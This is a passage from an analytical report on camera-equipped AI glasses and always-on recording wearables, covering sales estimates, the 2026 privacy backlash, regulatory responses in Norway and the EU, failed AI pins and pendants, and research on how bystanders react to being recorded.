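In *AI Glasses Market Poised to Hit 10 Million Units in 2026*, from the market research firm Omdia, the analyst Qiran Ju argues that Ray-Ban's appeal and EssilorLuxottica's distribution were the main reasons Meta achieved the breakthrough that Google never had. EssilorLuxottica owns Sunglass Hut, so people could try on a pair where they already bought sunglasses. But the brand cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta's first Ray-Ban glasses, released in 2021, never sold in the millions.

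Everyday usefulness probably mattered too. Asked why people use the glasses, a Meta spokesperson listed music, live translation and calls, none of which needs a camera. Meta has an interest in mentioning harmless uses, but some owners describe similar ones. One photographer told Engadget that he mainly listens to music and records family videos, and another owner mostly makes calls and films products. Ray-Bans also still work as sunglasses when the battery is flat. Sales do not show how often people use any of these features, as EconoTimes' *AI Glasses Put Captions in View as Global Shipments Reach 4.2 Million* (2026) points out about live captions and translation.

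Leaving out the display made the glasses cheaper and removed the part of Glass that people found strangest, which had also alerted bystanders to the camera. Customers in a Seattle bar could recognise Glass, whereas manufacturers now aim for designs "intentionally indistinguishable from ordinary glasses", according to *Smart glasses* (2026), a survey by the French regulator CNIL of the positions of G7 privacy regulators. The ordinary look that makes the glasses comfortable for the wearer also makes it harder for bystanders to know that there is a camera.

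Meta's answer is the flashing light, but some of the G7 regulators note that nobody has comprehensively tested, in real settings, whether such lights give people enough notice. CNIL argues in its own *Smart glasses* notice that the lights work only at short range and that some uses of the glasses do not turn them on.

### How many pairs?

Meta and EssilorLuxottica had sold about 2 million pairs by late 2024. They sold more than 7 million in 2025, according to EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026). Omdia's *Global AI glasses shipments reach 8.7 million units* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 shipments at a similar 7.4 million, nearly four times the year before. The market is still small compared with that for smart speakers.

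Estimates of how fast AI glasses shipments grew in the first half of 2026 differ. Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) reports that 4.2 million were shipped across all makes, 127% more than a year earlier. Meta shipped 3.4 million of them, according to the Omdia figures in EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). Tang's *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives the 263% growth estimate from Counterpoint, a rival firm.

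Counterpoint and Omdia disagree even on whether the market grew or shrank between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Counterpoint found that shipments of glasses without a display, 96% of the total, rose 22% (Horne, 2026, *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*). Omdia's totals imply a fall from nearly 7 million to 4.2 million. But Omdia calls 4.2 million a record, so it may mean a record for the first half of a year or may have revised its 2025 figures.

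The number of pairs is uncertain too. If Counterpoint counted about 7 million pairs in 2025, its growth rates imply more than 6 million in the first half of 2026, well above Omdia's figure. Omdia's figure seems safer because its 2025 count matches what EssilorLuxottica reported. Sataua quotes an estimate of about 2.25 million glasses without a display in the first quarter of 2026, which fits Omdia's half-year total better.

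### The 2026 backlash

According to Sataua, Wired reported in March 2026 that pickup artists and aspiring influencers were using Meta's glasses to film women without their knowledge and posting the footage online. The glasses became known as "pervert glasses". Reports that contractors had viewed intimate footage from owners' glasses added to the anger.

The owner of the 5 Point bar worried about this in 2013, when few people had done anything like it. By 2026, anyone could watch examples on Instagram.

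In April 2026, 75 civil liberties organisations, including the ACLU and EPIC, also urged Meta to abandon plans to add facial recognition to the glasses, arguing that it would make stalking and harassment easier. The criticism grew after reports that Meta's app contained code for an unreleased facial recognition feature. In August, Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council, quoted by CTV News, called the feature's release "only a matter of time". Meta has not ruled it out, whereas Google ruled out facial recognition in Glass apps in 2013.

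Some owners also tampered with the recording light. The glasses already disabled the camera if something covered the light, and on 7 July Meta announced a mandatory update that also disables the camera if someone has damaged the light. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* that Meta was removing advertisements for tampering services from Facebook Marketplace and might sue the people offering them. Meta rejected a shutter sound loud enough for bystanders to hear, which it considered impractical. It told Fortune that it had "built privacy into the camera for the glasses from the ground up", but Engadget found it vague about whether it would add further protections.

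Later in July Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the platform would take down videos that harass people, including many of the pickup clips. Meta owns Instagram, so it can remove such footage, but only after someone has filmed a woman and posted the video.

Bans followed, as they had with Glass. Monopoly Events, which runs Comic-Con events in Britain, banned the glasses in July after attendees and celebrity guests complained. The hacker conference DEF CON reportedly banned them without exception and told people with prescription pairs to bring other glasses. Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026) lists schools, courts, restaurants and entertainment venues among the places that had begun to ban them.

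Courts and exam halls, like the casinos and cinemas that banned Glass, have their own reasons to keep cameras out. The Comic-Con ban is better evidence of public dislike, because the people who might have been filmed had asked for the ban.

### Norway's proposal and the European regulators

Norway's government has gone further than any other national government. On 25 August its digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, promised stricter rules, such as a ban on recognising strangers' faces in public, but did not propose banning the glasses. That month the education minister asked schools and municipalities to ban them, and several did. Tung left the government soon afterwards, and her successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, reversed her position, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Digitaliseringsministeren vurderer forbud mot KI-briller*.

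Norway's government announced on 5 October that it wants to temporarily ban AI glasses in selected places while an expert group advises on permanent rules (*Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller*, 2026). The ban could cover schools, playgrounds, health facilities and gyms, and might extend to parks, beaches, museums and shopping centres. Fortune's headline, *Norway floats temporary but total ban on AI glasses* (2026), is misleading because, according to the article, people could still use the glasses privately and in some other places. The government is also considering exceptions, and Micaelsen has mentioned blind people as an example.

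Parliament has not yet passed the bill. On 23 November the government was still working on it, while several universities were writing their own rules, according to Digi.no's *Universiteter jobber med forbud mot KI-briller* (2026).

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued preliminary guidance on 13 October. Its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) explains who is responsible for a recording under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For example, a father filming his daughter in a park might also film a stranger on the next bench. If he sends the video only to the girl's grandmother, the regulation does not apply to him, because it exempts purely personal activities. If he posts it on a public account, he has to comply with the regulation, including its rules on informing the people he filmed.

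The exemption does not cover the companies. If the father asks the assistant about a tree and the stranger is in the picture, the company that analyses the picture may be responsible for the stranger's data, and it cannot pass that duty on to the father. The Board also warned, as EPIC had about Glass, that the fear of being filmed can change how people behave.

The Board wants recording to be obvious, for example through bright lights or sounds, and its chair, Anu Talus, said people "deserve clear warnings, not hidden surprises". EconoTimes adds that the Board encouraged manufacturers to limit continuous recording and blur bystanders. The privacy group NOYB points out in *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns* that enforcing the rules against wearers will be difficult, because people who are filmed usually don't know who the wearer was.

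Governments elsewhere have responded in different ways. California's governor vetoed a bill in late September that would have penalised people for secretly recording others with smart glasses in places such as changing rooms and doctors' offices. Australia's government has proposed restricting the glasses in federal workplaces. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain want a common EU position, Soares reports, but Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, expressed confidence in the existing rules.

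EssilorLuxottica said in response to the proposals that rules should protect people's rights, leave room for innovation and treat different technologies consistently. The call for consistency echoes Astro Teller's defence of Glass. It is a reasonable objection to banning camera glasses in a park where everyone has a phone, although a phone is easier to notice.

### Did the backlash slow sales?

EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables rose 20% at constant exchange rates in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026). In euros, it rose from €402 million to €486 million. Reuters reports in *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* (KSL) that sales of the glasses made with Meta grew more slowly than earlier in the year. EssilorLuxottica's share price had nearly halved over the previous year, and analysts attributed this partly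 to worries about smart glasses, including privacy.

The timing fits the backlash, which intensified in July. But the 20% figure is a poor measure of how many AI glasses people bought, because EssilorLuxottica's wearables also include Nuance Audio, its glasses for people with hearing loss. The company did not report the two separately, so AI glasses could have grown by more or less than 20%.

Revenue can also grow more slowly than unit sales. A company that sells 30% more glasses at an average price 8% lower brings in only about 20% more revenue. Meta's range became cheaper in June, just before the quarter began, so lower prices may be part of the explanation.

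The strong second half of 2025 is another likely cause of the slowdown. Omdia's figures imply that nearly four fifths of that year's shipments came after June, when Meta was releasing new models and selling in new countries. Growth from such a high starting point would have slowed even if nobody had complained. IDC, another research firm, expected slower growth before most of the bans. In June, IDC (2026) forecast that shipments of glasses without a display would grow about 19% a year, from 13.6 million in 2026 to 27.3 million in 2030.

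Some buyers may also have been waiting for other companies' glasses. Reuters reported in October that Google planned to launch glasses with its Gemini assistant by the end of 2026. Samsung was closer to releasing its first pair, according to *The first national ban on smart glasses could happen soon* (McNeal, 2026). Bloomberg reported that Apple plans to show its own next June and to make privacy a selling point, with more on-device processing and no facial recognition. These companies evidently expect the market to survive the backlash, though Apple's reported plans suggest that it sees Meta's reputation as an opportunity.

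This evidence rules out a collapse in sales but not a modest loss. Many of the people who object to the glasses were probably never going to buy a pair. *Smart glasses*, a leaflet from Poland's privacy regulator, UODO, quotes a survey in which 67% of French respondents considered the glasses a threat to privacy. A better test would compare sales in countries where the criticism was prominent with sales in countries where it was not. One owner Engadget interviewed thought the criticism was more prominent in English-speaking parts of the internet.

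### Owners who stopped wearing them

Engadget interviewed five creators, photographers and other enthusiasts about how the backlash had affected them:

- Danielle, a travel host in Florida, stopped wearing her glasses after reading about the contractors and about men filming women. She now calls them "a fancy paper weight".
- Christian Eisenbarth, a videographer in Los Angeles, has never used his outside his home because he is afraid that people will think he is a creep.
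- Martino Wong, a creator, still wears his but sometimes folds them and hangs them on his shirt in crowded places, to show that he is not using them.
- Will Kujawa, a video producer, had been thinking of buying a pair with prescription lenses. He still might, but would carry an ordinary pair as well.
- Jeremy, a photographer, uses his as much as before but has turned off cloud uploads.

Five people are too few to show how common any of this is, and Engadget was looking for people with something to say about the backlash. All five also had a professional or creative interest in the camera, and an owner who bought the glasses for music would have less reason to give them up.

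None of the five had met with hostility in person. The criticism they described was online, and they worried about what strangers might be thinking. But the Glass owner who wrote for Bike Hugger had faced awkward moments in person, even with his family. Owners of Meta's glasses probably avoid such moments because fewer people notice the glasses. But an owner who knows what people are saying about the glasses can feel embarrassed even when nobody recognises them.

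For the same reason, the speaker boom may be a poor guide. The 2019 disclosures made Amazon, Google and Apple look bad, and owners kept using their speakers in private, whereas the 2026 complaints make the wearer look bad in public. Glasses that an owner stops wearing because of the backlash still count as a sale, so the backlash could reduce how much the glasses record without showing up in EssilorLuxottica's results. Jeremy still films his family but sends less of the footage to Meta, so his reaction affects a later step of the capture chain.

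### Longer sessions and "super sensing"

Meta's glasses mostly record only when the wearer presses a button on the arm or says "Hey Meta, take a photo". The camera is off the rest of the time, so selling seven million pairs in a year does not mean that as many people are recording their days.

Some features run for longer, such as "live AI" sessions, which a wearer can leave running, and live translation, which has to listen throughout a conversation. Nobody has published figures on how long these sessions usually last or how many owners use them, so it is hard to say how much they add to the short clips and photos.

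Meta has been testing glasses that are closer to lifelogging. In July the Financial Times reported that the "super-sensing" prototypes record audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that the wearer can later ask the assistant about what they saw or heard. At one photo every five seconds, they would take 5,760 pictures in eight hours, about nine times as many as the students' SenseCams took in the same time.

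According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the report, Meta would not store the raw recordings, and the wearer could not open them. The system would still have to keep something to answer questions about past days, presumably written notes or some other summary of each scene. Such notes would take up far less space than video and might be nearly as useful to an assistant. Bystanders who are reassured that Meta deletes the recording might be less comfortable knowing that it keeps a description of what they said.

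Executives have discussed leaving the recording light off while these features run, though the plans could change. A light that stayed on all day would warn bystanders accurately, but it would also make the camera obvious in every conversation, much as it was with Glass. Leaving it off would contradict the Board's advice that recording should be obvious and weaken Meta's main answer to its critics, that people can see when the camera is on.

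Meta said it does not comment on internal prototypes. It pointed instead to its Aria research glasses, which it says can help people without capturing photos and videos as traditional cameras do. Meta announced its July update to the recording light in the same week that the report appeared. Mark McCreary, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, told Fortune that a cynic might see the update as a distraction from the prototype.

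## What happened to pins and pendants that record all day?

Meta's super-sensing glasses are still a prototype, but smaller companies have already sold pins, pendants and wristbands meant to be worn all day. Most of them sold poorly. Humane shut down its AI Pin in 2025, Friend shifted its focus from a pendant to a chatbot, and Meta bought Limitless and stopped selling its pendant. Amazon bought Bee, which makes a wristband, and released a new version in October 2026. Many people disliked the idea of these devices, but the companies' more immediate problem was finding buyers, and so few people owned one that hardly anybody had the chance to object in person.

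### Humane's AI Pin

Humane's AI Pin, which went on sale in 2024, was a small square worn on the chest, with a camera, a microphone and a laser that projected text onto the wearer's palm. The product failed, but its failure is poor evidence about continuous recording because the pin recorded only when the wearer tapped it. According to TechSpot, questions, answers, calls and texts all depended on Humane's servers.

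Humane hoped to sell 100,000 pins. By August 2024 it had sold about 10,000, counting accessories, and customers had returned more than $1 million worth, according to Tom's Guide's *The Humane AI Pin is officially dead*. At $699 each, the returns come to about 1,400 pins, roughly one in seven. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* reports that at one point people were returning more pins than they were buying.

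These were functional failures. Reviewers found the pin slow, hot and often wrong, and its charging case had battery cells that could catch fire. The reviewer Marques Brownlee called it "the worst product I've ever reviewed", according to Scientific American. In *Bee Here Now*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) blames its complexity, calling it roughly ten times too complicated. A buyer could have returned it for any of these reasons without being worried about privacy.

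In February 2025 HP paid $116 million for Humane's software, patents and some of its staff (Nolan, 2025, *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*), about half of the $230 million that investors had put in. HP did not want the pin itself. Humane told owners that their pins would stop working after 28 February and that it would delete all their stored data (PYMNTS, *Humane, Whose AI Pin Flopped, to Sell Assets to HP*).

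### Friend's pendant and the New York posters

Friend's pendant is a closer test, because it listened continuously. It sent what it heard through the wearer's phone to an AI model in the cloud, which replied with text messages like a companion's. In early October 2025 the founder, Avi Schiffmann, told Fortune (2025) that the company had sold about 3,000 pendants for a little under $400,000 but had shipped only 1,000 of them.

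By then Friend had spent about $1 million on advertising in the New York subway, more than twice its total sales. Dupré, in *New Yorkers Are Defacing This AI Startup’s Million-Dollar Ad Campaign*, counts over 11,000 ads in subway cars and 1,000 platform posters. Riders tore them down and wrote on them. Somebody archived the graffiti, much of which was about spying, such as "AI surveillance slop", according to *Vandals deface ads for AI necklaces that listen to all your conversations*. Other riders objected to the idea of an artificial companion and wrote "get real friends". The ACLU warned that hackers, companies or the government could use the recordings against the wearer. Schiffmann said he had expected the hostility and, according to Futurism, had left white space on the posters for New Yorkers to comment on them.

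The graffiti shows that some New Yorkers strongly disliked the idea. It is weaker evidence of how people react when a colleague wears a pendant, because only 1,000 customers had one and few riders can have met them. It also can't explain the low sales, because the campaign had been running for only a week or two when Schiffmann gave his figures, and most of the 3,000 buyers had presumably ordered before it began. Later that month Friend shifted its focus to a chatbot on the web, according to *Why Meta bought Limitless*, an analysis by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

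### Limitless and Bee

Limitless sold a $99 pendant that recorded conversations and, with an app, turned them into transcripts and searchable summaries. The company had started with Rewind, a program that recorded a computer's screen and audio. Sacra's *Meta Acquires Limitless For Wearables* puts the company's revenue at about $2 million by April 2025. Even if all of that came from pendants, Limitless would have sold only about 20,000.

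Sales of the Limitless pendant ended on 5 December 2025 because Meta bought the company. How well the pendant worked does not seem to have been the problem, and Siegler thought it perhaps the most promising of the early devices. Siroker's *Limitless has been acquired by Meta* promised existing customers free service throughout 2026 if they accepted a new privacy policy. Limitless cut off customers in the European Union, Britain, Brazil and four other countries, who had two weeks to download their transcripts before the company deleted them.

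Bee has lasted longer. Amazon's current wristband, the Bee Frontier, costs $75 and has two microphones, no camera and no screen. A button turns the microphones on or off, and a light shows when they are on. The owner can leave the device on all day to capture sound continuously, or set it to stop listening after, for example, 10 or 15 minutes without sound.

Amazon says that Bee processes conversations as they happen and never stores the audio. Bee does keep transcripts, and Amazon says that only the customer can open these and the summaries unless they choose to share them. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* describes a feature that tracks how users are feeling and "shifts in your relationships". *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option* (Rao, 2026) reports that customers get 14 days of memory free, and that a $12 monthly subscription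 adds more features, including a link to Alexa+.

Early versions of Bee tended to confuse the television with real conversations. Siegler, who bought the new version, was astonished by how well it worked. It soon identified his family members, their names and what they wanted, although he had never entered their voices. He called this "a bit creepy" and "sort of awesome". When a hotel charged him for a drink he had not ordered, Bee's summary of his conversation with the bartender confirmed his memory.

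Lifelogging cameras were seldom useful to their owners in that way. But Siegler admits that the summaries may not be fully accurate, and if Amazon keeps no audio, nobody can check one against what the bartender said. Siegler says that Bee can also make recordings, which seems to conflict with Amazon's account.

His review appeared ten days after Amazon announced the new models, and an owner's enthusiasm in the first week is a poor guide to whether they will still use the device a year later. It is unclear how many people own a Bee. Siegler could not decide whether every large technology company would copy it or venues everywhere would ban it.

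### What commenters thought of the Looki

The Looki L1 is the only one of these devices that captures pictures continuously, filming short clips when something around the wearer changes. It relies partly on AI software in the cloud to interpret them. Its sales are also unclear, but researchers have studied how people reacted to it.

Ma and colleagues collected comments posted on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and the Chinese network Xiaohongshu between August and December 2025, when the camera was new. They removed posts from Looki's own accounts and anything unrelated, which left 2,711 comments in English and 2,342 in Chinese. Software grouped the comments in each language by topic. A researcher then read a sample from every group to identify themes, and two colleagues reviewed the results.

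Several themes appeared in both languages:

- **Dystopian fiction.** Many people mentioned *Black Mirror* or *1984*. One wrote that "1984 wasn't supposed to be a product roadmap".
- **Privacy.** Some thought they had already lost it ("they already have everything"), much like the smart speaker owner who thought a little more data would not matter. Others asked whether recording strangers was legal.
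- **Care.** People saw a use for the camera in dementia, in nursing homes and in kindergartens.
- **Everyday use.** Some wanted it for class discussions or as evidence after a crime, and one called it "basically a body cam".
- **Value.** People asked about the price, the battery and whether there was a subscription.

English-language comments focused more on personal relationships. Commenters imagined proving a partner or friend wrong ("The amount of arguments I could win"), which is close to what Siegler did with the hotel. They also worried more about hackers and large technology companies. Chinese-language comments more often discussed employers and the state. People called the camera "a gift to capitalists", predicted "an upgraded social credit system" and described this kind of surveillance as unstoppable.

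Ma and colleagues suggest that cultural factors, such as a greater acceptance of hierarchy in China, explain the difference, but their data cannot test this. The two sets of comments probably came largely from different platforms, with different videos and audiences. The study does not give the share of comments under each theme, so it shows which opinions existed but not how common they were.

The study also covers only one product, as its authors acknowledge, and it looks at commenters rather than users. Most of them had probably watched a video about the camera but never worn one or sat opposite someone wearing one. About half of the Seattle café customers, who had sat near camera glasses, were indifferent to them. People with something to say are more likely to comment, so the comments probably make the public look more opinionated than it is.

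### Why meeting recorders sold

Plaud sells small recorders that people use in meetings, lectures, interviews and phone calls. They cost $159 to $189, and software turns each recording into a transcript, a summary and a to-do list. Plaud says it has more than 2.5 million users. Sacra's *Plaud must own note workflow* estimates that by September 2025 the company's revenue had reached a rate of about $250 million a year, split roughly evenly between devices and subscriptions.

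One of Plaud's recorders, the NotePin, is a pin, so people do seem willing to wear one. Unlike pins that record all day, it records a particular occasion when the user presses a button. Sacra mentions doctors, lawyers, plumbers and travelling sales staff, who talk to customers in person and have to write something down afterwards. They know before recording that they will need the notes, which lifeloggers rarely did. The other person in a consultation also tends to expect note-taking and can ask for the recorder to be turned off, while a dinner guest doesn't expect to be recorded or to have to ask.

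Plaud also differs from the pendants in that its customers can often treat the cost as a business expense, and its user count comes from its own marketing. But the contrast fits a wider pattern. Reuters interviewed technology executives, analysts and lawyers for BNN Bloomberg's *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) and found that some makers of AI devices were gaining customers faster among businesses than among consumers.

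None of these products clearly failed because bystanders refused to tolerate a working all-day recorder. Humane's pin worked badly and did not record all day. Friend met open hostility but had delivered few pendants. Limitless had little revenue, and Meta withdrew its pendant before it was common enough to provoke much reaction. Bystanders' objections could still stop Bee, and its success would be a much better test of how much those objections matter.

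### Why large companies bought the small ones

Sacra interprets Meta's purchase of Limitless as the end of the independent AI pendant, and argues that a searchable memory is worth more as a feature of a larger product. Amazon kept Bee's wristband on sale and connected it to Alexa+, which supports the second claim better than the first.

Amazon's purchase of Bee and Meta's purchase of Limitless are better evidence of what the buyers expect than of what consumers want. Bee had eight people when it joined Amazon in September 2025, according to The Star's *Amazon has big hopes for wearable AI* (2026), and Limitless had little revenue. A large company can buy firms of that size cheaply to get experienced staff and software early, even if the market takes years to appear.

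Ownership by a large company changes Bee's chances. Humane's pin stopped working when no one would pay for its servers any longer. Amazon reportedly lost billions of dollars on its devices without giving up smart speakers, so it could keep Bee going through years of weak sales. It also has an online shop, a widely used assistant and links to customers' email and calendars, which make a transcript more useful to it than to a start-up. The disadvantage is distrust of Amazon. Siegler suspects that the company launched the new Bee quietly for fear of a backlash.

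### What OpenAI, Apple, Meta and Amazon plan next

OpenAI's first device will probably sit in a room rather than be worn. The company paid $6.5 billion for io, the hardware start-up of the former Apple designer Jony Ive. *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bloomberg expects a speaker with a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own. *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (TechSpot, 2026) puts the price at $300 or more.

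In February, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's speaker would go on sale in early 2027 and would learn about its users and their surroundings. That suggests it will sense more than the commands people give it, but it is unclear from the reports whether it will watch all the time and what it will keep. If it does watch continuously, it will combine the placement that helped smart speakers spread with continuous capture, which they avoided.

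Apple's plans are less certain. In early 2026 The Information reported that the company was in the early stages of developing an AirTag-sized wearable with microphones, a speaker and cameras. Siegler thinks an upcoming Apple Watch feature sounds very similar to Bee, and notes that people are already complaining about unreleased Apple products of this kind.

In September, Meta announced the Muse Charm, a handheld device for its AI agent, Muse, that fits on a keychain (Fried, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions*). Meta describes it as a "notetaker" that can also set reminders and carry out tasks. It sounds closer to Plaud's recorders than to Friend's pendant, though Siegler expects it could do some of what Bee does.

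Amazon is the only one of the four already selling a device that clearly listens all day, a wristband. Its next device, the Bee Eclipse, will cost $100 and attach magnetically to the back of a phone, so its owner will not have to remember to put it on. Amazon says it will run for up to 21 days on a charge, three times as long as the wristband.

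## What makes people accept being recorded, and do objections fade?

People object less to a recording device when they know why its wearer has it and can tell what it is doing. Few people have ever met someone wearing a recording pin or pendant, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed one thing about a device or its wearer. Whether objections fade with time is harder to say. Wearers get used to their own devices, but the people around them still seem to mind.

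### What the wearer is using it for

In 2016 Halley Profita and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people online about somebody wearing Google Glass in public. According to *Social Tensions with Head-Mounted Displays for Accessibility* (Goodman, Jain and colleagues, 2019), participants found Glass more acceptable when the wearer had dark glasses and a white cane than when nothing suggested a disability. They also found it more acceptable when they learned that the wearer was using it to get around on public transport rather than to check email.

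The device was the same each time, so its looks and price cannot explain the difference. Some participants may have been reluctant to criticise a disabled person. Participants were also judging a stranger on a screen, and nobody was filming them. A workplace study that Goodman and colleagues cite is more directly about sharing data. Sighted people were more comfortable sharing details such as their social media accounts with a visually impaired colleague who used a head-worn device than with other sighted colleagues. They were more comfortable still if they could control what happened to the information.

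A blind person whose glasses look ordinary gets this goodwill only by telling strangers about the disability, which many would rather not do. And when an assistant describes a street to a blind wearer, the company still receives the faces of the people in it, just as it would from any other wearer.

### Lights, shutters and a microphone that waits for its wearer

Koelle, Wolf and Boll (2018), in *Beyond LED status lights*, studied how a body-worn camera should show people that it is recording. They found that status lights were often too subtle, according to *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025). *PrivacEye* (Steil, Koelle and colleagues, 2018) adds that people trusted a physical shutter more than a light or a purely software safeguard. Anyone can see when a shutter covers the lens, but a light reassures bystanders only if they believe that the camera cannot run without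 it, and the trade in tampering with Meta's glasses is a reason to doubt that.

Steil and colleagues built head-worn cameras with a shutter that closed automatically in private situations. They trained the software on about 70 hours of video from 17 students, who had rated how sensitive each moment was. The closed shutter blocked the camera's view, so the software used changes in the wearer's eye movements to decide when to reopen it. An assistant meant to track where its user left the keys would miss whatever happened while the shutter was closed.

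Wang and colleagues showed people in China where the recording light on camera glasses is and explained what it means. Even then, only 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers considered the light sufficient. Bystanders most often wanted a sound as well (72%). Among wearers, 59% also wanted a sound and 60% favored simply telling people, which only 35% of bystanders chose.

Another approach is to record less. MeMic is an experimental necklace that detects vibrations from its wearer's speech and turns on its microphone only while the wearer is talking. This is still continuous capture, because the wearer does not decide to make each recording, but it leaves out most of what other people say. Its designers recruited 168 people online and showed each one of two otherwise identical videos. In one, the necklace's microphone and light came on only when the wearer spoke, and in the other they were always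 on.

The 150 people who passed the attention checks answered on a six-point scale. Those who saw the always-on necklace gave an average of 4.39 when asked whether wearing it could be considered inappropriate, compared with 3.79 for those who saw MeMic, which is designed to record only its wearer. Both groups agreed that their device raised privacy issues, with averages of 5.08 and 4.76. Recording only the wearer reduced concern, but not by much, and MeMic can still pick up somebody who talks over its wearer.

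The light made a bigger difference. When participants compared necklaces with and without one, the average score for privacy issues was 3.74 with the light and 4.94 without it. These participants had just watched a video that explained the light, unlike somebody who sees a flash on a stranger's glasses in bright sunshine. That may be why this result seems to conflict with the finding that lights are too subtle.

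### What wearers will do for bystanders

For *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (2024), Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues asked 15 people, only some of whom had used camera glasses before, to keep a diary about the glasses for 14 days, and then interviewed them. The wearers felt responsible for protecting bystanders and sensed a stigma in wearing the glasses. They considered the existing recording lights ineffective and wanted more conspicuous ones, but they also wanted less noticeable ones that would not draw attention to the wearer.

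Wang and colleagues measured this conflict on a larger scale by surveying 232 people who used camera glasses or might do so, and 293 people who answered as bystanders. Both groups judged six situations: a street, a shopping centre, a work meeting, a hospital, a private party and a gym. On a seven-point scale, wearers on average considered recording reasonable in all six, from 5.92 for a travel video in the street to 4.17 in a gym. Bystanders were most concerned in the gym (5.46) and the hospital (5.26).

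Bystanders wanted more than wearers were willing to give. Across all six situations, the two groups differed significantly on limiting how the recording is shared and on asking permission first. In the gym, wearers were also less willing to explain what they were recording and why.

Wearers may do even less than they say. *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026) presents a US survey that the commercial website Security.org carried out in July. Of the 103 smart glasses owners surveyed, 4% said they always told people nearby that they were recording in public, and 23% said they never did. One in five had received a negative reaction while wearing the glasses.

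These owners may not be typical. Security.org estimates from its main sample of 1,096 adults that 13.4 million Americans own camera glasses. That is implausible, because sales and shipment figures from Omdia and EssilorLuxottica suggest a total of only about 15 million worldwide by the middle of 2026. The online panel probably included too many people who buy new gadgets, or some respondents misunderstood the question.

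Better technology does not easily resolve the conflict between wearers and bystanders. Wang and colleagues also interviewed ten pairs, each with a researcher or designer and an experienced wearer, about 12 ways to protect bystanders, and every approach had a drawback. A warning that everybody notices interrupts the conversation. Badges or gestures for refusing to be filmed require the bystander to act. Automatic face blurring takes control away from the wearer, and tracing a video back to its maker requires wearers to give up some of their own privacy.

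### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has a theory, contextual integrity, of why the same camera can be welcome in one place and resented in another. She set it out in a 2004 article and in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). According to the theory, people have privacy when information about them flows as the setting leads them to expect. A patient tells a doctor about a miscarriage because patients are supposed to tell doctors such things. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, that violates the patient's privacy, even though the patient gave the information freely.

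To judge a flow of information, Nissenbaum asks who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as a doctor's duty to keep it confidential or the consent of the person it concerns. Knowing that somebody was in a public place is therefore not enough to judge the flow. A woman talking in a bar expects the next table to overhear her, but she doesn't expect someone sitting there to post a video of her on Instagram, or a contractor to label the video for Meta.

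Most of the results fit the theory. The café customers in Seattle cared about both the camera and where a video might end up. Bystanders in Wang's study were most concerned in places where people expect others not to look, such as a gym or a hospital. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* cites research in which people wanted different kinds of notice depending on what a device captured and how well they knew the wearer.

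The theory also explains why better recording lights can solve only part of the problem. A man in a changing room might learn from a light that somebody is filming him, but that would not make the filming acceptable. Wang's groups disagreed throughout on two demands, sharing and permission, and both concern the terms on which information moves.

The private party fits the theory less well. Bystanders' concern exceeded wearers' by the most there, 0.79 points compared with 0.42 in the gym, even though friends might be expected to agree about what is normal among them. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody has yet settled the rules for devices that can record anywhere. If wearers and bystanders expect different things, we can't apply the theory just by asking what people expect. Nissenbaum replies by asking whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one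 did. This is a sensible question, but surveys can't answer it because it is a moral one.

People may also accept recording that doesn't meet their expectations. In Wang's study, 35% of bystanders said they would just accept being recorded in the work meeting, compared with 10–15% in the other situations. They may consider recording a meeting more normal than filming in a gym, or they may feel unable to object in front of a manager.

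### Wearers get used to it

Most of the evidence that people get used to recording comes from those who wear the device. Manson and Robbins report that in earlier research, people who carried a portable recorder that psychologists use to capture short snippets of sound from daily life found it unobtrusive and mostly followed the instructions. The MIT Media Lab describes a study in which older adults stopped regarding an always-on AI device as intrusive and came to see it as "integral" once it had repeatedly given them immediate help.

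In Wang and colleagues' survey, bystanders were about equally concerned however much they knew about camera glasses, while wearers who knew more were less concerned. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly found that new users thought critically about the glasses, while existing users examined them less closely.

Neither study followed the same people for long enough to show that anyone changed their mind. Experienced wearers may have been less worried to begin with, and those who felt uncomfortable may have stopped wearing the glasses, as some of the owners Engadget heard from did. Researchers have also had little time for longer studies. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 163 papers on smart glasses, of which 103 had appeared in 2024 or later.

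### The case that alarm passes

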